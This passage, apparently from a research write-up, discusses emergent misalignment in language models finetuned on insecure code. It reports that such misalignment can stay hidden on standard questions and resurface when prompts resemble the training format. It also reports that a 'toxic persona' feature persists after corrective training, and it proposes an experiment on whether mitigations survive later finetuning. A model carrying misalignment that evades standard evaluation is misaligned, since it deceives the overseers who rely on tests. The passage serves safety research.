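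Some of the behaviour can also remain hidden. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misalignment on standard questions was close to zero, but a prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised it about tenfold, to 0.41%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when a model trained on vulnerable code was corrected with health data, an internal "toxic persona" feature weakened but stayed above its original level. GRASP's score of zero on eight general questions therefore does not rule out misalignment on prompts that resemble the training data.

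I see no obvious reason why GRASP or truncation would protect a model in a later finetuning run. GRASP applies its projection only during its own training run and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged in the blocked direction. Truncation resets the deleted components to their original values, and ordinary training could build them up again. One could test this by finetuning the original model, a GRASP model and a truncated model on the same biased data without protection, and recording how many steps each takes to acquire the shortcut. If all three took the same number of steps, GRASP or truncation would have to be repeated with every new round of finetuning.
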